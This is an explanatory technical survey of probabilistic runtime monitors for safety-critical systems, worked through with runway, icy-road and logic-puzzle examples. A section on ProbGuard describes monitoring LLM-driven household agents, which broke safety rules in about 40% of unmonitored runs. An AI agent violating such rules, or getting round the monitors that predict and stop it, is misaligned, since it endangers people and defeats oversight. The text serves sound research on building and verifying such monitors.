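A table of this kind gives the error rate for one image but doesn't show whether a mistake in one image makes the same mistake more likely in the next. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a self-driving car's perception is safe enough, gives the example of a sensor misjudging an oncoming car's position. The errors in successive frames are independent if rain causes them, but not if the oncoming car's reflective surface does, because the surface is still there in the next frame.

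The small runway example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that on one approach in ten, low sun dazzles the camera, and it reports "blocked" at every scan whether or not a vehicle is there. On the other approaches it never reports a vehicle on a clear runway, and it detects a real one with probability 7/9. Averaged over all images, the camera has the same error table as before, with a 0.8 probability of detecting a real vehicle and a 0.1 probability of reporting one on a clear runway. After one "blocked" reading, the belief that the runway is blocked is also the same as before, 0.47.

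After two "blocked" readings, the belief rises to 0.80 if errors are independent. If the sun causes repeated errors, it falls to 0.36, because the second reading adds almost nothing and the vehicle, if there was one, may have left. The touchdown risk for a driver who always waits is then 0.24, compared with 0.35 under independence. A monitor that used the correct error table but wrongly assumed independent errors would therefore overestimate this risk by almost half.

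Repeated misses push the estimate the other way. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, describe a car that a laser-based detector had followed for some time and then missed in three successive frames. Suppose the tracking program had put the probability that the car was there at 99.9%, and that the detector misses 5% of cars. If the misses are independent, three in a row have probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000, and the probability that the car still exists falls to 0.11. The car was still there, and the detector found it again in the next frame.

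Their remedy is to add a yes-or-no feature called "detectable" to the car's state. Its value changes at random but tends to persist. With their settings, a car that was detectable a moment ago becomes undetectable with probability 0.025, and an undetectable one stays so with probability 0.525. Three misses in a row then have a probability of about 0.007, and the program still assigns a probability of 0.875 to the car being there. The filter needs no other change because it treats detectability as one more hidden part of the state.

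Motro and Ghosh tested this on ten recorded drives with 281 vehicles. They also let the program track false detections as objects, so that a signpost repeatedly mistaken for a car remains a suspected false detection. Tracking false detections raised a standard tracking score from 81.4 to 86.6 with a strong detector and from 60.6 to 74.7 with a simple one, while the "detectable" feature added only 0.2 and 1.3 points.

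Independence also matters when a system responds to a doubtful image by taking another. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested a check that rejects images on which TaxiNet is likely to err. It passed 82% of the images, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% without the check. In their model, the system takes up to ten images and aborts if none passes. Each attempt fails independently with probability 0.18, so the chance of ten failures in a row is less than 4 in 100 million. But if darkness caused the first failure, the other nine attempts would probably fail too, and the system would abort far more often than the model predicts.

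### Ranges instead of single probabilities

The probabilities of the vehicle's moves also come from counts, and the counts for rare moves are small. Skurka and colleagues therefore replace each probability with a range, which turns the HMM into an *interval HMM*.

The true risk of a landing depends on the hidden path, so no monitor can report it exactly every time. The *ideal monitor* is the one whose reports have the smallest average squared difference from the true risk. If the HMM is correct, the ideal monitor reports the average risk that forward filtering computes. After two "blocked" readings on the small runway, the true state risk is either 0.40 or 0.15. The ideal monitor reports 0.35, which never equals the true risk but has the smallest average squared error.

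A *cautious monitor* never reports a lower risk than the ideal monitor on any trace. A monitor that always reports 1 is cautious but useless, so the goal is the cautious monitor whose reports are closest to the ideal monitor's. One candidate uses an interval HMM and reports the highest risk over all HMMs whose probabilities lie within its ranges. If the true model is one of these HMMs, the monitor is cautious.

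Suppose we know from the data only that a waiting driver's vehicle enters with a probability between 0.05 and 0.2 at each scan. The table shows what we can then infer from the trace "blocked, blocked".

| Entry probability | Belief in "blocked" at scan 2 | Touchdown risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

The monitor reports 0.42. The lowest possible risk is 0.28, and Skurka and colleagues call the span between the two the *risk interval*.

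The calculation takes polynomial time because the program can treat a range of probabilities like a driver's choice. Any entry probability between 0.05 and 0.2 is a mixture of the two ends, so the program can treat the ends as two actions, like "wait" and "go", and use unrolling to find the worst scheduler. A state with many possible moves has many extreme combinations of probabilities, but the program doesn't have to list them. At each step it gives the most dangerous move as much probability as the ranges allow, then does the same for the next most dangerous, until the total is 1. Unrolling copies the model for each scan, so the worst case may use a different entry probability at each scan, which can only make the estimate more cautious.

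### Updating a range from data

The rule for learning the ranges comes from *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, a 2022 paper about planning. Every move that is physically possible starts with a range that excludes almost nothing, such as 0.01 to 0.99. Each range also has a *strength*, a pair of numbers that says how many observations it counts for. If *N* new observations of a state include *k* cases of the move, each end of the range changes to

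new end = (*n* × old end + *k*) / (*n* + *N*)

Here *n* is the larger strength if the observed frequencies fall within the old ranges. Otherwise *n* is the smaller strength, which gives surprising data more weight. Both strengths then increase by *N*.

The table shows one update of the probability that a vehicle enters from the "clear" state, using example starting strengths of 5 and 10.

| Scans observed | Entries | Ordinary estimate | Learned range |
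|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.0005 to 0.047 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.092 to 0.181 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.0999 to 0.1009 |

The first row shows the main benefit of using a range. If vehicles really enter on one scan in 100, there is a 37% chance that 100 scans contain no entry. An ordinary HMM learned from scans with no entry gives entry a probability of zero, so its monitor reports a clear runway after any number of "blocked" readings. A monitor that uses the range puts the probability that the runway is blocked at up to 0.67 after two "blocked" readings. This is too cautious, since the correct figure is 0.31, but the monitor does respond to the camera.

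The last row shows that the ranges can narrow too quickly. Skurka and colleagues prove that they close in on the true probabilities as the data grow without limit, if the learner starts with the right states and possible moves. But the width of a range shrinks in proportion to 1/*N*, while the random error in a frequency shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*N*. With 10,000 scans and a true entry probability of 0.1, the upper end falls below 0.1 almost 40% of the time. The shortfall is usually a few thousandths, which hardly affects the risk, but the proof that the monitor is cautious no longer applies. Whether the monitor overestimates the risk in practice has to be tested by experiment.

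Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, point out that separate ranges also lose information by ignoring connections between probabilities. If the entry probability at an airport is the same in all three of the aircraft's distance zones, 100 scans in each zone give 300 observations of one number. Each separate range uses only 100 of them, so it is wider than necessary. Schnitzer and colleagues propose learning the shared quantities and writing the probabilities as formulas in terms of them.

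### Sampling where the model is weakest

Simulated runs visit common states often, so the ranges there narrow quickly while those of rare states stay wide. To direct the sampling, Skurka and colleagues draw some traces from the system and compute the risk interval of each under the present ranges. If the average width of these intervals is below a chosen value, they stop learning. Otherwise, they take each trace whose interval is too wide, cut it off at various points, and pick hidden states that the system may have been in at those points. They start new simulations from these states, update the ranges with the results, and test again.

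This requires a simulator that can start in any chosen state and output the true states as it runs. Recordings of real landings alone would not be enough, because we can't put a truck in the middle of a real runway to see what its driver does next.

### How the learned monitors did

Skurka and colleagues tested the method on versions of the airport and evasion models and on a game of snakes and ladders. They repeated each experiment ten times, usually with 500 test traces. Because they had the true model, they could compare each estimate with the ideal monitor's.

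On an evasion model with 1,001 states, the ordinary learned HMM underestimated the risk on almost half of the traces, and the interval HMM almost never did. Most of the ordinary HMM's underestimates were small. To test how large the underestimates could get, the researchers built a model with fifteen sections, each harder to reach than the one before. The later sections appeared only a few times in the ordinary HMM's training data, and it rated some very dangerous traces as nearly harmless.

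They also gave the learner a coarser description of the system, with some variables missing. The proofs do not cover this case, in which the learner has the wrong set of states. In the coarse version of snakes and ladders, the interval HMM underestimated the risk on a noticeable number of traces, though on fewer than the ordinary HMM. This may be the most serious warning in the results for an airport, because nobody can be sure that a model includes everything that affects a driver.

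Directed sampling brought the monitors closer to the ideal in every comparison, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On the coarse version of a larger evasion model, it matched undirected sampling after exploring about two thirds as many states. On the smallest airport model, it made little difference.

The method did poorly on the larger airport models. With 10,760 states and traces of 125 readings, the interval HMM still erred on the side of caution, but its estimates, like those of every other method, were far from the ideal monitor's. On the full version of the model, which has 21,520 states, the method did not finish within 12 hours. Skurka and colleagues suspect that they stopped the learning too early and that dangerous paths are much rarer in these models. Such paths are probably rare at a real airport too.

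### Monitors that learn without a model

A monitor can also learn directly from data which traces tend to end badly, without a model of states and moves. Skurka and colleagues compared two such methods with their own. *Regression* fits a formula that turns a trace into a number. *Conformal prediction* adds a correction for error, based on runs that the learner has not seen. Suppose a program predicts how close an aircraft and a vehicle will come, and its predictions are checked against 99 further runs. If the 95th smallest error is 20 metres, the prediction for a new run from the same source will be within 20 metres of the true distance with probability at least 95%. This guarantee holds for any program and any system behaviour.

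Both methods did worse than the interval HMM when trained on the same number of samples. The regression monitor's rates of missed and false alarms changed too smoothly with the alarm limit to match the ideal monitor's, and on the coarse snakes and ladders it missed far more dangerous traces than the interval HMM. The conformal monitor was very inaccurate. Skurka and colleagues think this is because it was designed for systems in which the current state fully determines the next.

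The comparison favoured the interval HMM in other ways too. All the test systems were Markov models, and the learner had the list of possible moves in advance and the true states during training. The other methods used only the data a monitor would have. They may be the only option where no one can list the states, and they don't rely on the Markov property, which a stalled truck would break.

They also run quickly. The table gives their run times on the larger evasion model, for traces of 12 readings and a horizon of 20 steps.

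| Method | Time to learn (seconds) | Time per estimate (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Interval HMM, directed sampling | 110 | 20 |
| Interval HMM, undirected sampling | 220 | 20 |
| Ordinary HMM | 9 | 1.8 |
| Regression | 10 | 0.003 |
| Conformal prediction, on a graphics processor | 345 | 1.6 |

Twenty milliseconds is fast enough for a runway camera that delivers one reading per second, so speed alone would not be the deciding factor there, but it would be for a small device that checks thousands of signals a second.

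For rare dangers, the conformal guarantee is weaker than it may seem. It holds on average over all runs, so a monitor can be within its margin on the 95% of landings that are harmless and wrong on all the dangerous ones. The guarantee also requires new runs to come from the same source as the old ones. A change in traffic or weather breaks that condition, and it also makes the learned ranges of an interval HMM out of date.

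### Readings with uncertain times

Every method so far assumes that the monitor has the exact time of each reading. A camera image may arrive late, and an inspector may note only that a check happened in the first week of January. Badings, Volk and colleagues (2024), in *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations*, compute the highest risk over all the times at which the readings could have occurred. Their models are *continuous-time Markov chains*, whose state can change at any moment instead of once per scan.

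Suppose the waiting driver's vehicle can enter or leave the runway at any moment, at rates that give the same probabilities per scan as before. At scan 2 the monitor has one reading, which the camera took at some time between scans 1 and 2. The table gives the probability that the runway is blocked at scan 2.

| Reading | If taken at scan 1 | If taken at scan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Blocked" | 0.34 | 0.59 |
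| "Clear" | 0.11 | 0.04 |

After a "blocked" reading, the danger is greatest if the reading is fresh, whereas after a "clear" reading it is greatest if the reading is old, because a vehicle has had time to enter since. A rule that always assumed the reading was taken at the latest possible time would therefore underestimate the danger after a "clear" reading.

Badings and colleagues treat the unknown time as a scheduler's choice and then apply unrolling. There are infinitely many possible times, so they group them into blocks, such as all times from 0.2 to 0.8, and give each move a range that covers its probability at every time in the block. The result is an interval model with finitely many choices, which gives an upper and a lower limit on the answer. Splitting the blocks narrows the ranges and brings the limits closer together.

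The scheduler also has to choose the same time whatever the hidden state is, because the time of an inspection does not depend on what the inspector cannot observe. Badings and colleagues had no efficient way to enforce this restriction, so they ignore it when computing the upper limit, which is therefore safe but possibly too high. They get the lower limit by repairing a scheduler that violates the restriction.

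In one test, a small store holds zero to two items, and an observer can tell only whether it is empty. After four readings with uncertain times, the method placed the highest probability that the store will be empty within the next 0.1 time units between 0.083 and 0.087. In most tests, the lower and upper limits were reasonably close within a minute. For the largest model, with 576 states, they were still 0.73 and 0.78 after 49 minutes. The method is much too slow for a landing aircraft, and Badings and colleagues name real-time monitoring as a next step.

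### Predicting when an AI agent will break a rule

Researchers have recently applied learned Markov chains to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses one action after another. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that triggers only after ten minutes is too late to prevent a violation, so the ProbGuard monitor estimates the chance of one in advance.

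The designer describes the situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The program records runs of the agent and counts the moves between states. It then adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move it has never seen gets a small probability rather than zero. In the runway example, 100 scans with no entries would give an estimated entry probability of 1/102. The method produces only this single number, with no range to show how uncertain it is.

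During a run, ProbGuard finds the agent's current state and the probability that the agent will stay safe. If that probability is below a chosen limit, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's input. The designer can compute the probabilities for all states in advance, as with state risks, which cuts the delay from 430 milliseconds to less than 50.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent run by the model GPT-4o-mini, learning each Markov chain from 30 runs.

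| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if chance of safety is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop if below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop if below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most unsafe outcomes, largely by stopping the agent from doing anything. It reduced unsafe outcomes by 38 percentage points and completed tasks by 49. Warning the agent at the same limit was a better tradeoff, reducing unsafe outcomes by 27 points and completed tasks by 12.

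The second test used Apollo, a self-driving system that contains no language model, in seven simulated scenarios that ended in a traffic violation or a collision. ProbGuard raised an alarm before the violation in all seven. With a limit of 0.7, the longest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive, so the warning has no value. At 0.5 it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives. At 0.3 it raised none, and its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven came less than one second ahead, too late for a driver to do much.

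Thirty runs are also far too few for Wang and colleagues' statistical guarantee, which is meant to keep the estimated probability of staying safe within 0.1 of the true probability with 95% confidence. The household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and the driving scenarios between 185 and 1,016 even for a weaker form of the guarantee. The guarantee does not cover errors from choosing the wrong facts to describe the state.

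ProbGuard treats the state it computes as known, instead of keeping a probability for each state the system might be in. This matters little in the household simulator, where the program can look up whether the stove is on. In the driving tests, the state came from Apollo's perception software, which can be wrong about a traffic light or the distance to another car. On the small runway, a monitor of this type would treat the last camera reading as true. It would report a touchdown risk of 0.40 after both "clear, blocked" and "blocked, blocked", where the filter gives 0.28 and 0.35. After "blocked, clear", it would report 0.15 instead of 0.18, because it ignores the earlier sighting.

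## Can a simple monitor be proved correct before it is used?

Interval HMMs, filters and unrolling all require the monitor to do arithmetic during the landing. The alternative is to do the arithmetic beforehand and put only a *deterministic finite automaton* on board, which is a small fixed machine with a few internal states. After each reading, it looks up its next state in a table, and in certain states it raises the alarm. Bollig describes a similar division for ordinary runtime verification, in which analysis beforehand produces a monitor that then runs alongside the system.

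Van der Maas and Junges give two practical reasons for wanting such a machine. An on-board monitor may have little time and memory, and it is a safety-critical part that engineers must be able to examine thoroughly. A lookup takes the same time for every reading and requires no growing fractions or rounding. But someone has to show that the machine agrees with the risk calculation on every trace it could receive.

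### Missed alarms and false alarms

A *missed alarm* is a trace whose risk is above the limit but for which the monitor raises no alarm, and a *false alarm* is a trace whose risk is below the limit but for which it raises one. A monitor is *correct* up to a given horizon if it produces neither on any trace of at most that many readings. For a fixed horizon, a correct automaton always exists, because there are finitely many traces and a large enough automaton could store the right output for each.

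Van der Maas and Junges use two risk limits instead of one. The monitor must raise the alarm when the risk is above the upper limit and must not raise it when the risk is below the lower limit. Either answer counts as correct between the two, so a simple monitor does not fail the check because of a trace with a risk of 0.301, as it could with a single limit of 0.3.

A reader can check their icy road example in full by hand. The car starts on a dry stretch. From there it moves to an icy patch with probability 9/10 or leaves the road with probability 1/10. From an icy patch it moves to a dry stretch with probability 1/2, moves to another icy patch with probability 1/4, or leaves the road with probability 1/4. Once off the road, it stays there. The sensor reports "icy" both on ice and off the road.

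Three paths produce the trace "dry, icy, icy".

| True situation at the three readings | Probability |
|---|---|
| dry, icy, icy | 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40 |
| dry, icy, off the road | 9/10 × 1/4 = 9/40 |
| dry, off the road, off the road | 1/10 × 1 = 4/40 |

The paths that produce "dry, icy, icy" have a total probability of 22/40, and the car is off the road on paths totalling 13/40, so the risk is 13/22, or 0.59. The only other possible traces of up to three readings are "dry" and "dry, icy, dry", which have risk 0, and "dry, icy", which has risk 1/10. With the limit of 0.25, a monitor that raised the alarm after one "icy" reading would give a false alarm on "dry, icy", and one that waited for three in a row would miss "dry, icy, icy". The rule of two in a row is correct on all four traces.

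The same rule is correct for drives of any length. A "dry" reading proves that the car is on the road, so the risk depends only on the number of "icy" readings since the last "dry" one. The risk is 0.10 after one "icy" reading, 0.59 after two, 0.87 after three, and it keeps rising.

### Why checking every trace is harder than scoring one

Forward filtering scores a trace in a single pass. But to check a monitor, a program must rule out a mistake on every trace, and the number of traces grows exponentially with their length. If each reading can take two values, there are about a thousand traces of 10 readings and 34 million traces of 25 readings. The icy road example is easy to check because so many of its traces lead to the same belief.

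Van der Maas and Junges prove that no such shortcut works in general, by translating logic puzzles into monitoring problems. For example, one puzzle asks for true or false values of *x*, *y* and *z* that satisfy three conditions: "*x* or *y*", "not *x* or *z*", and "not *y* or not *z*". The matching system picks one condition, each with probability 1/3, and keeps the choice hidden. The sensor then reports a value for *x*, *y* and *z* in turn, each decided by a coin flip. The system ends in a dangerous state if the reported values satisfy the hidden condition.

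The readings do not show which condition the system picked, so the trace risk is the share of conditions that the reported values satisfy. The trace "true, true, false" satisfies two of the three conditions and has risk 2/3, while "true, false, true" satisfies all three and has risk 1. For a limit just below 1, a monitor that never raises an alarm is therefore correct only if the puzzle has no solution. With 100 unknowns there would be about 10³⁰ traces, and nobody has a method that solves all such puzzles quickly.

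Checking a monitor is *coNP-complete*. A single misjudged trace is enough to prove a monitor wrong, and anyone can verify the error by scoring that trace. No comparably short proof that a monitor is correct is known in general, and most computer scientists doubt that one always exists. Finding the riskiest trace is hard even to approximate. In the puzzle, it means satisfying as many conditions as possible, and unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time program can always get arbitrarily close to the maximum.

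### Turning the search into a choice of readings

These are worst-case results, so a clever search may still succeed on many practical models. Van der Maas and Junges turn the search for a missed alarm into a search for a *policy*, or scheduler.

The method first runs the monitor alongside the HMM, so that each combined state records both the true situation and the monitor's position. It then unrolls this combined model up to the horizon and adds the end states "danger" and "safe", as in the calculation for a single trace. Only paths that end with the monitor silent can reach these two states.

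The trace was given in the earlier calculation, but here the policy chooses it, one reading per step. If the policy chooses "icy", the model moves on to the states that would produce "icy", and the remaining probability goes back to the start. A monitor that waits for three "icy" readings stays silent on the plan "dry, icy, icy". This plan reaches "danger" with probability 0.325 per pass and restarts with probability 0.45, so the overall probability *x* of reaching "danger" satisfies *x* = 0.325 + 0.45*x*, which gives about 0.59. That is above the limit of 0.25, so the monitor misses an alarm on these readings.

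The problem is hard because the policy must choose the same reading in every state that belongs to the same step, since a trace contains only one reading per step whatever the hidden state. Van der Maas and Junges enforce this by giving all states of a step the same colour and requiring one choice per colour. Without this restriction, a policy in the logic puzzle could report *x* as true in states where that satisfies the secret condition and as false in other states, so unsolvable puzzles would seem to have solutions. Badings and colleagues left a similar restriction out of their upper limit.

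The search runs in PAYNT, an existing tool for finding policies under such restrictions, which can rule out many policies at once. It lifts the colour rule for a group of policies and uses ordinary model checking to compute a risk that none of them can exceed. If that risk is below the limit, PAYNT discards the whole group. Otherwise, it splits the group and tries again.

For false alarms, the search instead looks for a trace with an alarm and the highest probability of reaching "safe". Minimizing the probability of reaching danger would not work, because a policy that restarts forever never reaches danger and would always have the lowest probability without describing any trace.

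### Building a monitor from its mistakes

A method that finds mistakes can also help build the monitor. L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, learns an automaton through two types of query. A *membership query* checks whether the automaton should accept a particular sequence, which for a monitor means whether a trace should raise an alarm. An *equivalence query* checks whether a complete automaton is correct and, if not, returns a sequence on which it is wrong. Van der Maas and Junges answer membership queries by computing the risk of the trace, and equivalence queries by using the policy search.

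To illustrate the loop with the small runway, suppose the driver always waits, the state risk is 1 when the vehicle is on the runway now, the limit is 0.6 and the horizon is four readings. The first proposal is a machine with one position that never raises the alarm. The check returns the counterexample "blocked, blocked", whose risk of 0.80 is above the limit. The learning program then compares traces by whether they should trigger an alarm and whether they should trigger one after a further "blocked" reading.

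| Readings so far | Risk now | Risk after one more "blocked" | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.47 | quiet |
| clear | 0.02 | 0.50 | quiet |
| blocked | 0.47 | 0.80 | watch |
| blocked, clear | 0.10 | 0.59 | quiet |
| blocked, blocked | 0.80 | 0.89 | alarm |
| blocked, blocked, clear | 0.18 | 0.65 | watch |
| blocked, blocked, blocked | 0.89 | 0.91 | alarm |

Traces with the same two answers share a position, so the next proposed machine has three positions. Each "blocked" reading moves it one position towards "alarm", and each "clear" reading moves it one back. This machine is correct on every trace of up to four readings. The obvious rule, which raises the alarm only when the last two readings are "blocked", would miss "blocked, blocked, clear, blocked", which has risk 0.65.

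The machine fails on the five-reading trace "blocked, clear, blocked, clear, blocked", which has risk 0.61 but leaves the machine in "watch". To fix this, the learning program would have to add positions to the machine just to separate this risk from the 0.59 of a shorter trace. With a lower limit of 0.60 and an upper limit of 0.62, the machine can stay as it is.

With these two limits, the monitor is correct for traces of any length. The risk is always between 0 and 0.133 in "quiet", between 0.132 and 0.615 in "watch", and between 0.614 and 0.91 in "alarm". Whatever the reading, any risk in the current position's range moves into the next position's range, so the risk never leaves these ranges. This argument is easy because a belief over two states is a single number. With hundreds of states, the ranges become regions in hundreds of dimensions, and van der Maas and Junges leave the proof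 for unlimited traces to future work.

A membership query needs a yes or a no even when the risk lies between the two limits, so the learning program uses a third limit between them. *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) provides a machine-checked proof of Angluin's algorithm. The safety of the finished monitor does not depend on this proof, because the last equivalence check establishes that the monitor is correct. A bug in the learning program could waste time but could not let a bad monitor through, whereas a bug in the checker could.

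### What the method managed

Van der Maas and Junges built a tool called ToVer and tested it on small versions of the airport, refuelling and evasion models, on the icy road, and on snakes and ladders. The HMMs in the checking tests had between 3 and 397 states. The table shows how long it took to prove that a finished monitor has no missed alarms and no false alarms, with a single limit of 0.3.

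| Model | Horizon | Positions in the monitor | No missed alarms (seconds) | No false alarms (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icy road | 10 | 2 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Icy road | 25 | 2 | under 1 | 1,246 |
| Refuelling, 132 states | 10 | 31 | 6 | 6 |
| Airport, 128 states | 10 | 394 | 1,257 | 470 |
| Snakes and ladders, 101 states | 16 | 489 | 1,439 | 4,854 |

The published count of traces covered in the refuelling test is 10²², which looks too high because ten readings with 72 possible values allow at most 4 × 10¹⁸ sequences. The published count for the false-alarm check on the icy road with 25 readings is 10¹¹, but two possible values per reading allow only 67 million sequences of up to that length. Fewer than 200,000 of these can occur, because a dry stretch never follows another dry stretch in this model. A program could score them all one by one in far less than the 1,246 seconds the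 check took. The counts probably include plans that match no possible trace, and they are a poor measure of what the search achieves.

The comparison with sampling is stronger evidence for the method. A *conformance query* tests the monitor instead of proving it correct. A program draws random traces from the model and compares the monitor's outputs with the computed risks. The table shows the results for an airport model with 88 states and a horizon of ten.

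| Method | Learning time | Monitors proposed | Positions in the final monitor | Highest risk without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, single limit of 0.3 | 4.1 hours | 41 | 209 | 0.30 |
| Proof, limits of 0.1 and 0.35 | 2.2 hours | 25 | 107 | 0.33 |
| Sampling only, limit of 0.3 | 7 minutes | 57 | 261 | 1.00 |

The monitor that learned from samples raised no alarm on a trace after which the danger was certain. It had passed a test with up to 100,000 random traces, but a test of that size has only about a 10% chance of including a trace whose probability is one in a million. Sampling led to missed alarms in 6 of 38 cases and to no false alarms. ToVer still starts each check with up to 200 samples, because they catch the crude mistakes of early proposals with less computation than a proof does.

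Sampling wasn't always faster, and its monitors were usually at least one and a half times as large. Leaving a gap between the limits made ToVer's monitors two to five times smaller.

Most runs had a horizon of only ten readings, or ten seconds of a landing if the camera delivers one reading per second. Junges and colleagues ran their in-flight methods on traces of 500 readings. On an airport model with 235 states and 50 possible readings, sampling and learning with a single limit both exceeded the allowance of 24 hours or 15 gigabytes of memory. With a gap between the limits, ToVer finished in a little over five hours and produced a monitor with 554 positions.

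The horizon also affects how the monitor behaves on longer traces. The answer to a membership query is "no alarm" for every trace longer than the horizon, so the monitor may learn to count readings. This is probably why the icy-road monitor has eight positions for a horizon of three but only two for a horizon of ten. A monitor that counts readings could stop raising alarms after the horizon, however dangerous the road is, so an engineer must either reset it in time or test its behaviour beyond the horizon.

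### When choices are open

ToVer works only for HMMs. Junges, Seshia and Torfah (2025), in *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty*, applied the same loop of queries to MDPs. They could still answer the membership query for a single trace, because unrolling finds the worst-case risk in polynomial time. They had no exact way to answer the equivalence query, so they relied on conformance queries, which check a sample of traces. The guarantee is therefore weaker than ToVer's, since a sample can miss a rare trace. Their monitors are decision trees, which classify a trace through a series of tests on the readings. They describe their results as initial.

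In *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Torfah (2025) aims for a monitor that raises the alarm when a sum over the system's true paths exceeds a limit. Each path contributes its probability, times the chance that it produces the readings, times its risk. The trace risk divides this sum by the probability of the readings, which makes it a conditional average. On the small runway with a waiting driver, two "blocked" readings give a sum of 0.0456 and a trace risk of 0.80. The limit on the sum would have to shrink as the trace grows, or the monitor would raise no alarm on any long trace, including the dangerous ones.

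### What the proof leaves open

A proof from ToVer establishes that an automaton agrees with the risk calculation for one HMM. If that HMM misrepresents the airport, the monitor may be wrong there even though the proof holds for the HMM. The three-position runway machine is correct if vehicles enter with probability 0.1 per scan. If they enter with probability 0.2, a single "blocked" reading puts the risk at 0.67, above the upper limit of 0.62, but the machine is still in "watch" and misses the alarm. If they enter with probability 0.01, the machine raises the alarm after two "blocked" readings, when the risk is only 0.31.

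Skurka and colleagues allow for such errors by giving each probability a range, but their monitor does its calculations in flight. An engineer with a fixed machine could repeat the check for several entry probabilities before any aircraft carried the monitor. This would reveal the missed alarm at 0.2, though each check covers only the probabilities it uses. Repeated camera errors are harder to catch this way, because someone would have to think to add a hidden state for them before the proof begins.

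## When should the estimate trigger an abort?

In the tests so far, the researchers chose the alarm limit themselves, often 0.3. For an abort, the limit should depend on how bad an unnecessary abort and a collision would each be. Suppose a go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing, climbs and tries again, has a loss of 1 and a collision has a loss of 100. If the collision probability is *p*, the average loss is 100*p* for landing and 1 for aborting, so the aircraft should abort when *p* is above 0.01. In general, the limit is the loss from an abort divided by the loss from a collision. A limit of 0.3 would suit an abort only if a collision were about three times as bad as a go-around.

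Going around can also end in an accident. If such an accident has probability *q* and is as bad as a collision, the limit rises to 0.01 + *q*.

On the small runway, the touchdown risk is never below 0.15, so this rule would abort every landing. The examples here therefore use the same camera but assume that vehicles are on the runway much less often.

### What one more reading is worth

Suppose the runway is blocked with probability 0.02, the vehicle will not move before touchdown, and the aircraft can take one more scan without penalty. Landing immediately has an expected loss of 2, and aborting immediately has a loss of 1. The aircraft can also wait for the reading, then abort if it is "blocked" and land if it is "clear".

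The camera reports "blocked" with probability 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.114. That reading raises the probability that the runway is blocked to 0.14, far above the 0.01 threshold, so the aircraft aborts. A "clear" reading lowers it to 0.0045, so the aircraft lands. The probability that a vehicle is there and the camera misses it is 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, so the expected loss from waiting for the reading is 0.114 × 1 + 0.004 × 100 = 0.514, about half the loss from aborting at once.

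For any probability *p* that the runway is blocked, the camera reports "blocked" with probability 0.1 + 0.7*p* and misses a vehicle with probability 0.2*p*. Waiting therefore costs

0.1 + 0.7*p* + 100 × 0.2*p* = 0.1 + 20.7*p*

The expected loss from waiting is less than the 100*p* from landing if *p* is above 0.1/79.3, or about 0.0013. It is less than the loss of 1 from aborting if *p* is below 0.9/20.7, or about 0.043. The best plan is to commit to landing if *p* is below 0.0013, wait if it is between the two limits, and abort if it is above 0.043.

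A "blocked" reading raises the belief from 0.0013 to only 0.01, and a "clear" reading lowers it from 0.043 to only 0.01. Below 0.0013 or above 0.043, the aircraft would do the same thing whatever the camera reading, so a reading there has no value, though it does no harm if it uses no resources.

If the extra scan costs *c*, the limits move to (0.1 + *c*)/79.3 and (0.9 − *c*)/20.7. A cost of 0.1 narrows the waiting range to between 0.0025 and 0.039. At a cost of 0.693, the limits meet at 0.01, the estimate at which a reading is worth most. A scan that costs more than 0.693 is never worth taking.

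A go-around also leads to another approach, which has its own expected cost. *Threshold Structure of Optimal Policies in Restart POMDPs* (2026) models this kind of choice with a controller that, at each step, either does nothing or restarts from a state drawn from a fixed distribution. Suppose every approach starts with a 2% chance of a blocked runway and allows one free scan. If *V* is the expected cost of an approach, an abort costs 1 + *V*, and *V* = 0.114 × (1 + *V*) + 0.4. This gives *V* = 0.58, so an abort costs 1.58 instead of 1, and the limit after the last reading rises from 0.01 to about 0.016.

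### Why the limit falls as touchdown approaches

With several scans left, the aircraft faces the same three options after each reading. Mathematicians call this an *optimal stopping* problem, because the only question at each step is whether to stop collecting readings and act. The solution works backwards from the last chance to abort, as the touchdown risk does, but it assigns a cost to each belief instead of each state:

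V₀(*b*) = min { 100*b*, 1 }

Vₙ(*b*) = min { 100*b*, 1, *c* + Σ P(*z* | *b*) Vₙ₋₁(*b*_z) }

Here *b* is the belief that the runway is blocked, *n* is the number of scans left, *c* is the cost of a scan, and *b*_z is the belief after a reading *z*. V is the *value function*, the lowest expected cost from each belief. The table gives the results for *c* = 0 and a stationary vehicle.

| Scans left | Commit to landing below | Abort above | Expected cost from a belief of 0.02 |
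|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.043 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.00016 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.00002 | 0.48 | 0.25 |

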